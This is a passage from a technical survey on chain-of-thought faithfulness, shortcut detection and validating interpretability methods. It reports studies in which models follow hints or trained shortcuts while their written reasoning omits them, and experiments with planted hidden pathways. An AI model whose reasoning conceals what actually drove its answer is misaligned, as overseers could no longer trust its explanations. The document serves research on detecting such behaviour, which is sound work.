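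### Does the answer depend on the prompt or the reasoning?

A hint can affect an answer directly or by changing the reasoning that leads to it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text. For each token, they compute the length of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token. Let $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ be the sums of these lengths over the prompt, the written reasoning and the answer. The two measures are

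$$\text{prompt share} = \frac{G_P}{G_P+G_C+G_A}, \qquad \text{reasoning share} = \frac{G_C}{G_P+G_C+G_A}$$

A high prompt share suggests that the model bypasses its written reasoning. The scores come from the gradient norm, which also did well at finding planted words in BERT.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two open-weight reasoning models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also had the lower prompt share and the higher reasoning share, as the researchers expected. An alternative measure, based on how much the answer changes when the model's access to its reasoning is blocked, ranked the two models in the wrong order.

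Comparing two models is weak validation, since a measure unrelated to faithfulness would order them correctly half the time. The sums grow with the number of tokens, so a model may get a higher reasoning share just because it writes longer reasoning. The comparison also provides little evidence about input-level detection, which would require the scores to distinguish between responses from the same model.

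The measures could also miss the kind of hint-following found in Claude. When Claude wrote 0.8 to reach 4, its final answer may have depended on the written 0.8. The reasoning share could then be high even though the hint determined the reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also deliberately trained a shortcut into a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. They gave it arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. Overall accuracy levelled off near 75%, which a model can achieve by copying the guess. When the guess was wrong, the model copied it more often as training went on, but rarely mentioned it.

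They tried several changes to training. In one, only the tokens of the written reasoning contributed directly to the parameter updates. This raised the share of responses that mentioned the guess and gave the highest accuracy when the guess was wrong. They also trained a larger model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only during testing. There, the same change did not reduce how often the model followed hints, but it made the model more likely to reveal that it was following one.

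### Resampling the reasoning

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hint acts at one point in the reasoning or throughout it. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and hints in which a professor favoured a wrong option. They asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, then kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses choosing the hinted option by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one response that followed the hint without mentioning it.

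Macar and colleagues then cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, added the part before the cut to the same question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, whereas it should jump at one sentence if the hint had acted at a single point. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Hinted responses contained the word "Wait" 30% less often.

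The gradual increase in the answer's probability may reflect blending, in which the hint and the question both influence the reasoning throughout, but any argument for an answer should produce a similar increase as it proceeds. Unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong option could help separate these explanations. If the probability rose in the same way there, the increase would reflect how arguments build up rather than how hints work.

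### The dispute over unmentioned hints

Researchers disagree about what it means when a hint changes a model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the omission as a failure of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation must include every critical cause and a decisive hint is one. They also require the steps to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion to depend on the steps, and the reasoning to follow appropriate standards such as logic. They cite an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

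*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network performs many computations in parallel, so any account in ordinary language must leave some out, but it can still describe how the model reached its answer. In the paper's tests on three small models, at least 80% of the responses that followed a hint did not mention it, in line with earlier work.

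They then applied other tests to those responses. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. When the hint came from a professor, the answer changed for about 20 to 40% of responses from one Llama model, and mostly for less than 20% from the other two models. In another test, they made the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For the same Llama model, at least half of the responses they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

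Their main new evidence comes from repeated sampling. If $c$ of $n$ responses that follow the hint also mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen responses mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. For professor hints, this reached almost 0.9 at $k=16$ for a Gemma model, and stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For hints in tags or in black squares marking an option, it barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava interpret an increase as a sign of incompleteness and a flat line as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

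The increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because this score rises with $k$ whenever some responses mention the hint and others do not. If every response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, the score at $k=16$ would be 0.89. That would show the model can mention the hint, but any single response would still omit it 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger point. Their causal analysis found that unmentioned hints changed the answer partly by changing the reasoning, and Macar and colleagues' results agree. Reasoning that omits what biased it can therefore still help determine the answer, rather than only justify it afterwards. Barez and colleagues accept that tests based on whether a model mentions hints can overstate unfaithfulness, and they do not require an explanation to list every computation. But they argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still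 dangerous.

How much the reasoning matters also depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one reasoning step and made the model continue from there. A Gemma model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The type of error does not mainly explain these differences, because changing a number in harder arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. A general conclusion about written reasoning would hide this variation, which is a form of switching between relying on the text and bypassing it.

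For detecting a shortcut, whether an omission hides the cause of the answer matters more than whether the explanation is called "unfaithful" or "incomplete". Claude's account of 36 + 59 left out its rough estimate, but either method would have given the same sum. Its account of the cosine left out the hint, and a different hint would have changed the answer, so only this account would mislead someone trying to predict when the model will fail.

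### From cases to rates

The Claude cases show that one model can compute an answer on some prompts and work backwards from a hint on others. They do not show how often it does either, because the successful graphs are not a random sample of the model's behaviour. The researchers chose the prompts with a good idea of what they would find, and the graphs are more likely to succeed when attention is not the important part of the mechanism.

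If graphs were readable for a quarter of the prompts, and half of those graphs showed hint-following, the overall share of hint-following could be anything from 12.5% to 87.5%, even if every readable graph were correct. Lindsey and colleagues faced this problem when they studied how Claude writes rhyming poems. In about half of the poems, they found features for a rhyming word that Claude had selected before starting the line. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

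Asking the same question with and without a hint gives more reliable numbers because it does not depend on a readable graph. The share of motivated responses is roughly a minimum for how often a model uses the hint, since the model may also use it when it agrees with its own answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models followed an answer prefilled in their response more often than one given in a tag, and resisted hints most on algebra problems. A different mix of hints and questions would therefore change the share even if the model stayed the same. In quirky language models, by contrast, the experimenters set the intended rule for each name, but the model may not have learned it.

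## How to validate a detector of alternation

A detector of alternation can report two mechanisms where a network has only one, or miss a second mechanism. One approach to detection is to compare the circuits behind different groups of inputs. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach for both errors in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They ran it on models that should use a single mechanism throughout and on models they had trained to use two.

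### Circuits that differ although the mechanism does not

The negative control is a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and must then produce the target. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands.

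Each circuit was found by removing every edge in turn and keeping only those whose removal changed the output by more than a set amount. Doing this for five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three fresh samples of words per condition, gave 75 circuits.

The circuits' edges depended on word frequency. The overlap of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small in every model (0.013 to 0.032) but always statistically distinguishable from zero. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. These differences alone don't show that the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms.

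Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the extra edges do. They called the edges that appear in the circuits of all five conditions the core, and the edges that appear in only one condition band-specific. Let $\Delta_{b\to b'}$ be the gain in accuracy on band $b'$ from adding the edges specific to band $b$ to the core. With $B$ conditions, the transfer efficiency is

$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b'\neq b}\Delta_{b\to b'}}{\Delta_{b\to b}}$$

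Transfer efficiency is near 0% if the edges help only their own band, and near 100% if they help every band equally. It averaged 81% in the smallest model and 93% to 97% in the other models. In the largest model, the band-specific edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the other bands, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement found transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%.

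The likely explanation is redundancy. If several paths through the network can do the same job, the search has to keep one of them, and slight differences between the prompts can determine which. About nine in ten band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three samples from their own band, so most of these edges reflect an arbitrary choice between paths.

Band-specific edges still helped their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to how they disabled the other edges, because it nearly vanished when they set those edges to zero instead of giving them values from a scrambled prompt. This evidence is weak for the three largest models, because zeroing the edges almost destroyed their performance and left gains of at most 0.4 points to compare. When the researchers used average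 values instead, the advantage in these models was larger (4.8 to 6.9 points) but not statistically significant. The edges may therefore still be slightly specialised by word frequency.

They also swapped internal states between prompts, measuring interchange intervention accuracy at the position where the model predicts the next word. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether that prompt came from the same band. However, the swaps worked best in roughly the last fifth of the network, where the model may already have found the word to copy. The swaps therefore show that the model stores its answer in the same way for rare and common words, but not that it finds the answer in the same way.

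The task is also a useful negative control for other detectors, because word frequency affects processing inside these models. The prediction settles later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the network's depth, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. A detector that compares activations with those from a trusted set of common words might well flag the rare ones, even though the model copies both by the same rule.

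High transfer between two groups suggests only that the property separating them, in this case word frequency, doesn't determine which mechanism the model uses. If the model alternated on some other basis and both groups contained the same mixture of strategies, their circuits would also transfer.

### A task with two known routes

A method that never found a difference between mechanisms would pass the negative control. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task that requires two mechanisms. Each prompt consists of a cue token, six random tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. Under one cue, the model must answer with the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence. Under the other, it must ignore the six tokens and look up the query in a fixed table that it memorised during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different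 correct answers.

They trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, and seven learned both rules with more than 99% accuracy. Before looking for circuits, they used a separate method to check whether the two rules depended on different components. In three of the four layers, they disabled all attention heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, and then did the same for the feed-forward layers. A model passed if disabling one set of components lowered its accuracy by at least 50 percentage points on one rule and at most 10 on the other, and disabling the other set did the reverse. Six of the seven passed. In one of them, disabling attention reduced accuracy on the copying rule from 100% to 0% and left accuracy on the table rule at 100%, while disabling the feed-forward layers reduced accuracy on the table rule to 20% and left copying at 99%.

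The method that had found high transfer between frequency bands gave very different results on these six models:

| Measure | Word-frequency bands | Copying and table |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap within a condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Edge overlap across conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency across conditions | 0.81 to 0.97 | −0.056 |

The negative transfer efficiency means the edges specific to one route slightly lowered accuracy on the other. Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.141 by chance, so the two routes share little. All six models met criteria the researchers had set in advance: a transfer efficiency below 0.5, nearly equal performance on repeated samples of the same route, and an overlap at least 0.15 higher within a route than across routes.

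The table also shows why a low overlap between circuits means little unless one knows how much circuits from repeated samples overlap. In the largest Pythia model, two circuits for the same band of words shared only 38.5% of their combined edges.

The method succeeded in all six models tested, but the routes in those models separate cleanly. Bayat Makou and colleagues excluded a seventh model, which failed the check because its table route also used attention. That model had learned both rules, so it also alternates between them. Changing the token after the query's earlier occurrence should change its answer under one cue but not under the other. It would have been a valuable test, because the strategies of a large pretrained model may well share components. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their control does not show whether the method would detect competing mechanisms that arise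 naturally in large pretrained models.

The task is also easier than detecting a shortcut because its two rules almost always give different answers and the researchers told the method which cue each prompt had. To make it harder, one could add prompts in which the token after the query's earlier occurrence is also the table's answer, so that the two rules agree, as a shortcut and the intended mechanism usually do. The detector would also have to sort the prompts without seeing the cue labels.

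### A validation procedure

These controls test a comparison between groups of inputs, but the same logic applies to an attribution method that judges inputs one at a time. A full validation would have six steps:

1. Establish that the model alternates, and on which inputs, without using the detector.
2. Use matched pairs and conflict inputs to do so.
3. Run the detector on a comparable model that does not alternate.
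4. Compare it with much simpler detectors.
5. Test it on cues that had no part in its design.
6. Confirm a sample of its verdicts by intervention.

For the first two steps, consider CLIP and four images: a cat and a dog, each with and without the word "Goose". Ideally the images are edits of one photograph, so that they differ only in the animal and the word. Let $f$ be the raw score for "cat", before conversion to a probability. The quantity to measure is

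$$I = \big[f(\text{cat}) - f(\text{dog})\big] - \big[f(\text{cat, word}) - f(\text{dog, word})\big]$$

Each bracket is the effect of changing the animal. If the model blends the two kinds of evidence, the word does not alter this effect and $I$ is 0. If the model switches completely to the word, changing the animal has no effect when the word is present, and $I$ equals the whole effect of the animal. Values in between mean that the word partly displaces the animal, as it probably does in CLIP.

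A ceiling on the score can look like alternation. In the earlier example $\min(1, s+v)$, the intended feature $v$ has no effect when the cue is at full strength ($s=1$), even though the model has no gate. Repeating the measurement with a weaker cue distinguishes the two cases. At $s=\tfrac12$, $v$ affects the score again in the model with a ceiling, but still has no effect in a model with an open gate.

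Conflict inputs are good for proving that a gate exists, but they make detection too easy because the network's answer often reveals the shortcut. Several of the backdoor tests described earlier had this weakness. Once the conflict inputs have shown what opens the gate, validation should also include inputs on which both strategies give the same answer, such as an image of a goose with the word "Goose" printed over it. Labelling these as shortcut cases assumes that the gate works the same way when the strategies agree.

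The best comparison model for the third step receives the same cue but blends it with the object. Experimenters could start with two separate networks, one given only the object and the other only the cue. Adding their scores gives a model that must blend, and using the cue's presence to choose between them gives a model that must alternate. The two combined models would give the same answers whenever both networks are right. If a detector flags images with the cue equally often in both models, it is detecting the cue rather than alternation. Clark and colleagues' networks trained on uninformative watermarks served as a similar comparison in tests of whether a model uses a cue at all.

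Comparing an attribution method with simple detectors shows how hard the test is. In the two-route task, a program that reads only the cue token would identify every prompt's route without access to the model. Text-recognition software would do well on the CLIP test. If such a program does as well as the attribution method, the test has not shown that the method reveals anything about the model's computation. Other sensible comparisons are plain activations, the model's confidence and, for methods that group inputs, random partitions.

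Holding out cues makes such programs less effective. In the two-route task, each rule could have several cue tokens, some of which the detector's designers never see. Holding out whole kinds of cue is better still, for instance by developing a detector on corner markers and testing it on tinted images. Performance can vary a lot between kinds, as it did between image cues and text cues in *Which Modality Decides?*. The designers should also fix the layer, reference input and threshold before the test, because choosing the best of many settings afterwards inflates the result.

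The strictness of the test can matter as much as the inputs. Many studies of circuits keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, not just the connections that the search selected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 22 to 85 points. Such a lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look complete, which would hide real differences between mechanisms.

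### How many flags are right

A detector with good error rates can still be wrong most of the time if shortcuts are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that the model answers by the shortcut, $t$ the share of these that the detector flags (its sensitivity), and $a$ the share of all other inputs that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + a\,(1-\pi)}$$

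Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the model uses the shortcut on 1% of inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 involve the shortcut, and the detector flags 74 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 74 of the 569 flags, or 13%, are correct.

| Inputs answered by the shortcut | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 94% |

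Many of the experiments in earlier sections used about as many shortcut cases as normal ones, as in the last row. The same detector would give very different results on ordinary data, where the shortcut might be rare.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the shortcut is. If the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 75% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If shortcuts make up 1% of inputs, almost nine out of ten of this detector's flags would be wrong, despite its high AUROC. For half the flags to be right at a sensitivity of 74%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.75%.

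Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, treat the same problem in medicine, where a small trial may see no side effects by luck. If a test of $n$ independent cases produces no events, the upper limit on the true rate at confidence level $1-\alpha$ is

$$1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

When no events occur in $n$ cases, the upper limit on the event rate is the highest rate at which such a run would still have a probability of at least $\alpha$. With 20 clean inputs, no false alarms and 95% confidence, the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%. A common approximation, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the rule of 3, divides 3 by the number of cases, giving 15%.

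If the false-alarm rate were 14%, only about 5% of the flags in the example would be right. So a detector could raise no false alarms on 20 clean inputs and still be wrong almost every time it flags an input. For the 15 clean digit inputs and 10 clean X-rays in *Which Modality Decides?*, the upper limits on the false-alarm rate are 18% and 26%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 clean inputs without an error, and ruling out one above 0.75% takes about 400. These inputs have to be independent, so running the detector three times on each of 100 images does not count as 300 inputs. They also have to resemble the inputs people will use the detector on.

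The same uncertainty affects estimates of how often a model uses a shortcut. In the example, the detector flags 5.7% of all inputs. Knowing both error rates exactly, one could correct for them and recover the true figure of 1%:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - a}{t - a} = \frac{0.0569 - 0.05}{0.74 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

But someone who believed that the false-alarm rate was 4% instead of 5% would arrive at 2.4%, more than twice the true share.

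### Confirming flags by intervention

Checking each flag with an intervention can remove many false alarms. For an image with a suspicious word, one can erase the word and see whether the score changes, then restore it and change the object. If such a check confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, it would confirm about 67 real cases and 25 false ones among the 569 flags in the example. Real cases would then make up 73% of the confirmed flags, compared with 13% of the original flags. This assumes that the detector and the check make unrelated mistakes. The improvement will be smaller if a strong cue in a blending model can cause both to err.

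Checking only the flagged inputs cannot show how many cases the detector missed. In the example, it missed 26 among 9,431 unflagged inputs, or about one in 360, so finding more than a few would take a very large random sample. Estimating sensitivity with planted cues takes much less work.

### When the intervention changes the strategy

An intervention can also alter the mechanism it is supposed to reveal. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers in written steps. To add 435 to 111, for example, the model first adds 400 to get 511, then writes 511 again and adds 30 to get 541. The researchers changed the repeated 511 to 611 and checked whether the next result became 641, as it should if the model relies on the repeated number.

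The model followed the edited number in only 21.1% of 256 problems. When Kang and colleagues repeated the edit while forcing the model to use attention patterns from other, unedited problems, that rate rose to 73.3%. Attention patterns from edited problems gave 14.7%, so forcing the attention did not by itself cause the increase. The low original rate therefore does not establish that the model usually ignores the written step and gets the result some other way.

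The edit made the text inconsistent, because the model had written 511 just before the 611. The model seems to detect this inconsistency and shift its attention away from the edited number. When the researchers changed both numbers to 611, the model followed them every time. Someone who tried only the first edit would have greatly underestimated how much the model relies on its written steps when they are unedited.

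Replacing the number's internal representation at a single layer gave similar results. The model mostly used the replacement when the change was in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept its original result when the change was earlier or later. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the text for errors, so a change made after them goes undetected. A very late change presumably comes after the model has computed its answer.

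The edit may change how much the model relies on each strategy instead of switching it from one to the other. Kang and colleagues found that the model often gave some probability to both the original and the edited result on the same problem. The effect was also strongest for this step of the addition. When the model only had to copy the final sum, it followed the edit less often with its attention fixed to ordinary patterns than with its attention free to vary, so freezing attention is not a general remedy.

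This makes other experiments that insert errors into written reasoning harder to interpret. Jia and Mu found a low rate of wrong answers on school mathematics, but this may be partly because the model is good at spotting errors, not because it ignores its reasoning when the steps are correct.

An intervention can also mislead by producing the expected answer through a route that the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention put a network into internal states that it does not reach by itself. It also constructed examples in which such states activate hidden pathways while the results seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

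Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but an intervention could activate them by pushing the model's internal state outside its usual range. Liu and Chen could tell whether a successful intervention had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

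Interventions that use training to search for the most effective change were especially vulnerable. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", these searches found the planted pathways whenever the pathways were easy to exploit, and 81% to 100% of the searches' successes depended mainly on those pathways. In those cases, a high success rate was not evidence about the mechanism the model normally uses. Swapping in a value from a real prompt involves no such search.

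One might hope to recognise misleading interventions by how far they move the internal state from its normal values. On the pronoun task, two common measures of this distance had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway often needed only a small push. Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens afterwards. Let $m$ be the model's preference for one answer over the other after the intervention. They run the intervention again while keeping every later neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, which gives a preference $m'$. Their score is the preference that disappears, relative to a typical one:

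$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(m)\,(m - m')\big)}{\mathrm{median}\,|m|}$$

The method identified the misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. That is reassuring for ordinary activation patching, but this criterion can miss other misleading successes. When Liu and Chen applied it to the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the misleading successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations of activations.
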